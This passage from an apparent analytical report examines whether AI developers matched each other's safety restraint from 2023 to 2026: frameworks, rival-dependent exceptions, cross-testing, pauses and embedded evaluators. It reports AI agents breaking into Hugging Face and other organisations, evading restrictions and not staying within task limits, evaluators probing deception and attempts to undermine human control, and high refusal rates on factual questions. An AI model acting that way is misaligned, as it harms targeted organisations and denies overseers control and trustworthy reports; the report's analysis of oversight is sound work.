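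Toner sat on OpenAI's board but wrote the report in her job at CSET. Altman complained to her that it criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. According to the *New York Times*, he told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded her and that the report could harm OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating the company. Toner defended the report as academic research. Senior OpenAI figures then discussed whether she should leave the board.

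On 17 November, the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. The dispute over the report was one of several causes of conflict and does not explain the dismissal by itself, but it shows that praise for one developer's restraint can embarrass another. Altman objected to the comparison, and there is no sign that it led OpenAI to delay anything.

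### How safety frameworks spread, 2023–2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, listed the safeguards each level required, and committed Anthropic to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Other developers published comparable documents over the next two years.

| Date | What happened |
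|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks, and xAI publishes a draft |
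| August 2025 | xAI publishes a final version |

Governments were pressing all the companies at the same time, so the others may not have been following Anthropic, although the order of publication suggests they were. Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. Before its AI safety summit that November, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs within about a week of that deadline.

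Government pressure therefore explains the timing of the later frameworks better than Anthropic's example does. Anthropic probably influenced their form more than their timing, since most of them also tie safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability. But METR had developed that idea before Anthropic adopted it, and it encouraged other developers to adopt it too.

Some developers copied limits as well as the format. OpenAI's first framework barred it from releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and from further developing one whose risk remained "critical". Google DeepMind's first framework was more tentative and recommended safeguards that the company hoped to have in place by early 2025. The Seoul signatories promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

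But each company set its own thresholds, judged whether it had crossed them and could rewrite the rules, so the limits bound it only as long as it wanted them to. Rosenstock compares easily faked signals to the bright colours of poisonous frogs. Harmless frogs that evolve the same colours also keep predators away, but they make the warning less reliable. Similarly, a careless developer can publish a framework much like a careful one's.

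The companies' actions are better evidence than the wording of their safety frameworks. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. In July, OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT Agent. Both companies accepted extra work and the risk of blocking some legitimate requests, so their frameworks had some effect. But OpenAI was probably following its own plan rather than copying Anthropic, because it had already warned that its upcoming models might pose this risk. Neither company is known to have stopped training a model because of its framework during this period.

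Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so a new framework from one of them is no longer evidence that it is voluntarily copying a competitor.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models, 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Both published their results on 27 August.

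Anthropic and OpenAI each reported strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude Opus 4 in most of the tests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers.

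This is clear reciprocation, because each company let a competitor scrutinise it in return for the chance to scrutinise that competitor. The conditions also made reciprocation easier. The companies agreed on the exchange beforehand, so neither had to expose itself first and hope the other would do the same. They tested only models that customers could already use, which revealed almost nothing about unreleased models or the pace of research, and neither had to delay a product.

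The exchange did not make them less competitive in other areas. In early August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. Rivals can thus cooperate on a narrow safety task while competing for customers, provided they can separate the two.

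### Promises that depend on rivals, 2023–2026

Developers that publish safety rules may fear that a less careful competitor will overtake them. Several of their frameworks therefore include exceptions that depend on what rivals do.

| Policy | When the exception applies | What the developer may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development bringing catastrophe close | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments |
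| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Reconsider adopting its own | None stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully increasing severe risk and remain more protective than the rival |

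Unlike tit-for-tat, these exceptions mostly work in one direction. They let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival is careless but do not oblige it to do more when a rival becomes more careful. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a two-way offer because it implies that the company is more likely to keep its safeguards if others adopt similar ones.

A threat to relax could still encourage restraint if rivals feared the consequences, but OpenAI's conditions largely rule this out. To make the exception safer, they require that an adjustment not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, which leaves a careless rival with little to fear beyond a slightly faster competitor.

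Anthropic justified its 2024 exception by arguing that it would add little risk once another developer was already creating a serious danger. This is plausible for misuse, because criminals who can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model gain little if Claude's safeguards are weakened. The argument is much weaker for the danger of developers losing control of their own systems, because a second careless developer can add nearly as much risk as the first.

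These exceptions can also let the least careful company set the standard. Suppose two developers block 95% of dangerous requests and a third blocks 60%. If the first two only have to stay safer than the third, both could drop to 61%. The third would have no new reason to improve, and even if it later reached 95%, the others would not have to return to that level unless their policies required it.

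The developer that benefits from the exception also decides whether it applies. This is hard to judge honestly, particularly since companies define dangerous capabilities differently. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, which at least lets others challenge its reasoning. It does not appear to have announced one by early 2026.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause. Under the new policy, it would delay development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and considered the danger serious. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) says the policy essentially allows the company to release models it has classified as dangerous if a competitor has already released a comparable or better model.

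Anthropic cited competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation as its reasons. A spokeswoman said policymakers had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety, and denied any connection with the company's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The revised policy rewards reciprocation to some extent, because Anthropic also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. But its commitment to delay applies only if it has a lead, so a rival that catches up releases it from that commitment, however careful the rival is. If the leading American developers are as close together as Amodei says, that condition will seldom be met.

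Anthropic is not known to have paused under its old pledge, so rivals had no known pause to exploit. The company lacked confidence that others would stop if it did. Its decision to drop the pledge is therefore evidence that publishing similar frameworks had not created enough trust to sustain a costly promise, although its growing revenue would also have made a pause more expensive.

In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the research group's chief AI scientist, argues that Anthropic's policies had always focused on distant catastrophes at the expense of present harms, and that the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. Anthropic's voluntary delays later in 2026 are evidence against its caution being only marketing. They also show that a developer may restrain itself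 without a standing promise, but rivals then have no rule for predicting when it will do so again.

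## How did AI developers respond to the pauses and release limits of 2026?

Between April and December 2026, AI developers limited access to dangerous features in similar ways and let in some outside evaluators, but they rarely slowed their training because a competitor had. OpenAI promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, and two months later it signed up four outside organisations on narrower terms. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed a training run, and no competitor is known to have delayed one in response.

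| Date in 2026 | Developer | Step | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Offers Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | The model's skill at exploiting software flaws |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announces a two-week pause in part of its training | The Hugging Face break-in |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Reports pausing some training and outside cyber tests | Break-ins by its own models |
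| 3 September | OpenAI | Begins releasing GPT-6 Astra with restricted cyber abilities | The model's cyber risk level |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Promises embedded evaluators | Faster AI progress and the Hugging Face break-in |
| 12 September | OpenAI | Promises to match them | Anthropic's promise |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Pauses training of its most capable models | New security incidents |
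| 28 September | OpenAI | Reportedly shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| 15 October | Anthropic | Announces that METR's team has started | Its September promise |
| 16 November | OpenAI | Announces agreements with four evaluators | Its September promise and a White House accord |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announces a training delay, a 14-day wait and a hold on general releases | By its own account, no incident |

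### Limits on cyber models

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered it first to organisations that could use it to repair important programs before criminals had similar AI. Amodei says the company held Mythos back until June and lost much of its lead by doing so. In his November essay, he writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that at other times it doesn't, or has no real choice.

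OpenAI also restricted its strongest cyber features, but it had started before Mythos Preview came out. In February, it launched a programme that gave vetted security professionals more access than the public had, and it expanded the programme in April. OpenAI turned away fewer potential customers than Anthropic did because verified defenders could apply for access, whereas Anthropic mostly chose its own partners.

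OpenAI went further in September, when it judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full cyber abilities.

By then the two companies' limits looked similar, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI was following Anthropic. OpenAI's programme predated Mythos Preview by two months, and any company would want to avoid blame for a major cyberattack, whatever its competitors did.

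### Pauses after accidents

On 18 August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

Anthropic reported pauses of its own on 31 August. It had halted outside cyber tests and, for several weeks, stopped using some of the riskier simulated environments in which it trains models. Its own accidents explain this choice better than OpenAI's example does, although it may have been following OpenAI. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during the outside cyber tests that it halted.

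By 25 September, after further incidents in which its agents got around restrictions, OpenAI had begun a second, broader pause that covered training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but outsiders could not check whether it had met that condition. Three days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for its tasks.

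OpenAI was now the first mover, and its competitors kept launching products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, followed by Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Google released its four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Both companies were selling new models in the months when GPT-6.1 Astra would have competed with them.

Opus 5.5 came out before OpenAI's second pause became public, so it was probably not a response. The later launches could have been responses, but companies usually plan launches well ahead, and neither Anthropic nor Google is known to have brought one forward. Both companies were more likely indifferent to the pause. Anthropic had asked the industry to slow down in September, but it did not publicly match OpenAI's broader pause that month.

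### The appeal of 12 September and the replies

By Amodei's account, Anthropic's first move was partly a response to a competitor's accident. He asked the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents might take over the entire internet. He wrote that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

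Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but he was not asking anyone to halt training. He thought taking even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

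Giving evaluators access exposes a developer to criticism and leaks, but it does not directly slow training. Anthropic's unilateral promise was therefore easier for a competitor to match than a delay would have been.

Altman agreed the same day that the industry should slow its pace, and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to anything. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He also said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. If so, Meta gave up more than xAI did, despite Musk's support for the appeal. But outsiders cannot tell when Meta would otherwise have released the model.

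President Trump had rejected guardrails by 14 September, saying that the only one AI needed was a strong, smart president. This set back Amodei's second step, because competitors need the government's permission to coordinate their pace without legal risk.

On 29 September, however, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, but it gave the companies a reason other than Anthropic's example to admit outsiders.

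### Have the evaluators arrived?

Anthropic announced on 15 October, about a month after its promise, that METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. According to Reuters, Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

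OpenAI took another month. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and how well OpenAI monitors its models | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
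| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks on site, with findings for OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, these evaluators will be able to see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and talk to the engineers responsible. This access exposes OpenAI to the risk of leaks and embarrassment, so its response goes beyond praise.

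But Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Amodei had proposed ongoing, employee-like access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a temporary team with "scoped rules of access", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week exercise on one set of tests. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent evaluation. He also considers the four organisations good choices and hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

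Under an unusual restriction, Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If an engineer said that managers had ignored a warning and left no written record, OpenAI could decline to confirm this. Apollo Research could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. A month earlier, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help evaluators discover such problems.

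OpenAI can also ask for cuts to protect confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research considers its right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. A competitor may therefore be able to judge how much to trust a report without seeing all the evidence.

By mid-November, Anthropic had let METR's staff into its offices and systems, while OpenAI had signed agreements for its first phase and was still settling some later work. OpenAI's response is best described as partial matching. Altman made his promise on the day of Amodei's appeal, more than two weeks before the White House accord, so the accord cannot explain why he made it, though it may explain why OpenAI carried it out. When OpenAI announced the assessments, it said they supported its commitments under the accord and,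 as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's promise.

OpenAI also had other reasons to invite outside evaluators. It had worked with METR before, including on the Hugging Face investigation. ITPro reported that California sued the company in the week of its announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI was probably negotiating its agreement with four evaluators well before then, but the lawsuit gave it another reason to show that it was accepting scrutiny.

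### The delay of 30 November and OpenAI's reply

Anthropic's November steps went beyond scrutiny and affected when it would train, use and sell its models. It delayed pretraining by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker says the pause will last until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse. Anthropic had also put off the full internal use of one model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

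Anthropic says the delay helped it move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says dozens had already moved and more than 100 others would follow. Moving that many people would be expensive, but the figures come only from Anthropic, and the number of security problems reveals little unless we know how serious they were.

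Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in capabilities research is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every leading developer. If a developer finished a model that advanced the frontier every six weeks, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of this research for a third of the time. With a 60-day wait, the next model would be finished before the last one became available, so the researchers would always be at least one model behind.

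According to Diario TI, Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, although he hopes to formalise them over time. Presenting them as experiments makes them easier for Anthropic to start, but competitors have less reason to follow if they doubt the measures will last.

OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked every leading developer to make the same commitment.

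They did not announce a delay to match Anthropic's. Constantin reports that they instead pointed to the September pause and the competitive disadvantage it created, and argued that shared rules are needed so that cautious developers do not fall behind. OpenAI can fairly say it had already made a sacrifice, but it did so two months before Anthropic's announcement, so it was not responding to Anthropic's delay.

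The companies also want different things. Amodei wants binding law because a single company that ignores voluntary rules could endanger everyone. Altman and Brockman called for common standards without saying who would enforce them. In a post that NDTV Profit quotes, Altman described the proposal as a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI could support both proposals and still keep its current pace until someone settled the details.

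OpenAI may also have wanted to distinguish itself from Anthropic. On 25 November, Axios reported that AI leaders were clashing over "surrendering human free will" (story recommended in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). OpenAI's post five days later emphasised human control and freedom. The timing is as consistent with OpenAI continuing that argument as with it responding to Anthropic's delay.

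### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Google kept releasing models throughout the autumn. It says that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranks first on an index of coding agents compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Developers use such agents to write the software for their next models. According to Freedom Bunker, Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process that Amodei wants to slow down.

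Google initially restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, and it signed the White House accord. But it is not known to have delayed a training run in response to OpenAI's pause or Anthropic's.

Google knew by mid-September that Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down and by late September that OpenAI had paused. It then released four models in about five weeks. All four came out before Amodei's November announcement, so they are better evidence of how Google responded to his September appeal. Google may have finished training the models earlier, so the releases do not show whether it changed the pace of its research.

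Neither Meta nor xAI is known to have matched Anthropic's November delay. Meta had delayed a Muse model earlier, and Musk had endorsed the September appeal without offering a comparable sacrifice. Both companies signed the White House accord, but signing does not establish whether they have given evaluators the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR.

Chinese developers also continued to release models. Xiaomi, for example, released its MiMo-V2.6 models in September, the month of Amodei's first appeal. No leading Chinese developer is known to have announced a pause in reply. China and the United States agreed in September to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which could make a later agreement easier. But Amodei also asks the United States to keep its limits on chip exports to China, so Chinese companies may see his appeal as an attempt to preserve an American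 lead.

### Reciprocation, shared accidents or positioning

Altman's promise on evaluators is the best evidence that OpenAI reciprocated. It came on the same day as Anthropic's promise, covered the same measure, and led to agreements that give outsiders access to valuable secrets. No new OpenAI incident that day explains the timing. The later agreements are weaker evidence, because the White House accord, the California lawsuit and the aftermath of Hugging Face also pushed OpenAI toward them.

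Accidents explain the pauses of August and September better than imitation does. Anthropic stopped the tests in which its models had gone wrong, and OpenAI paused after its agents had evaded restrictions. If the companies had mainly been following each other, their pauses should have been more alike, and at least one should have come without a recent incident.

Accidents do not fully explain the pauses. Google's and Meta's models had also broken into other organisations, yet neither company is known to have announced a training pause as broad as OpenAI's in September. Their incidents may have been less serious, or their managers may have judged the danger differently. Anthropic says that no incident led to its November delay, but in September Amodei had used OpenAI's accident to argue for a slower pace. An accident at one company may therefore have contributed to restraint at another whose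 own recent record did not require it.

Employees also pressed for change. Constantin lists a July appeal by 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic among the forerunners of OpenAI's November proposal. Companies whose employees make similar demands may take similar steps without copying each other.

The timing of several announcements is consistent with commercial positioning. Anthropic published its November essay 11 days after its stock market debut, and had released new models 10 days before it. Tech Trenches notes that the company told investors in October that the training delay was part of a risk that could reduce its revenue and slow its progress, then presented the delay in November as leadership on safety. The delay could be both, because a company has to warn investors about a costly choice even if it makes that choice for good reasons.

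Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June, applied only if every rival slowed down too. By November, Anthropic had dropped that condition and begun a delay on its own. This makes it harder to argue that Anthropic supports slowing down only when it would lose nothing by it.

Critics also accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to benefit the companies those rules are supposed to restrain. HotAir's opinion piece *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals would give power over the whole industry to auditors with financial and personal links to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei talks a lot about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off.

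Some details of the proposals count against this charge. Amodei's rules would apply only to leading developers, so small start-ups would be exempt. Regulators could block Anthropic's training and releases, and following the rules would not protect the company from lawsuits. OpenAI has also chosen METR as an evaluator, which it probably would not have done if it thought METR served Anthropic. But a challenger approaching the frontier would have to meet the same obligations with less money, and companies that choose their own evaluators may favour friendly ones. HotAir would have less reason to suspect the auditors if a public body selected them.

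Positioning and reciprocation can also happen together, as in Amodei's "Race to the Top". If Altman promised evaluators because he did not want OpenAI to look less careful than Anthropic, he was following Anthropic's example for commercial reasons. A response made for those reasons may last only as long as staff and customers notice it. They can see that OpenAI has announced evaluators, but few will study the rules on attestation and cuts.

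### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November, up $14.57 from the previous close, according to ABC News. Investors do not seem to have considered the essay a disaster, but the delay may still have hurt Anthropic.

The October prospectus had already disclosed the delay, so investors could have taken it into account before they bought shares at the initial price of $83. On 30 November they learned the length of the delay, the 14-day wait, the hold on general releases and the proposals for new laws all at once, so no one can tell from the share price which of these they liked. If investors expected the laws to burden competitors more than Anthropic, the shares could rise even if they thought the delay was expensive.

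Index funds also had to buy the shares at the close that day. The Straits Times reports that the price was already up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading, so roughly half of the day's rise came before the funds bought. Other traders may have bought early because they expected this demand, so even the morning's rise doesn't reliably measure their reaction to the essay.

The shares were already volatile before the essay. They rose more than 10%, from below $83 the week before the essay to $91.88 at the last close before it, without any announcement of restraint on that scale. Anthropic had been listed for only seven trading days, too few to show how much its share price normally moves in a day.

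Usage would be a better measure of whether customers leave, but the training delay cannot yet have affected it. Anthropic's existing models remained on sale, as Rojas notes, and customers had received Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier. A model that begins pretraining in January instead of November would normally reach customers months after pretraining starts, so any loss of business from the delay should appear then. The hold on general releases could have an effect sooner, if a competitor launches a better model while Anthropic is withholding its own.

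Even several months of usage figures would be hard to interpret. Suppose Anthropic's share of business customers fell from 40% to 36% by next summer. The delay might have caused the drop, but so might a strong Gemini model, a price cut by OpenAI or a shortage of chips. A useful comparison would show whether customers who needed the withheld models left more often than those who did not. Without such evidence, neither Anthropic's critics nor its supporters can say how much business the company lost by withholding the models.
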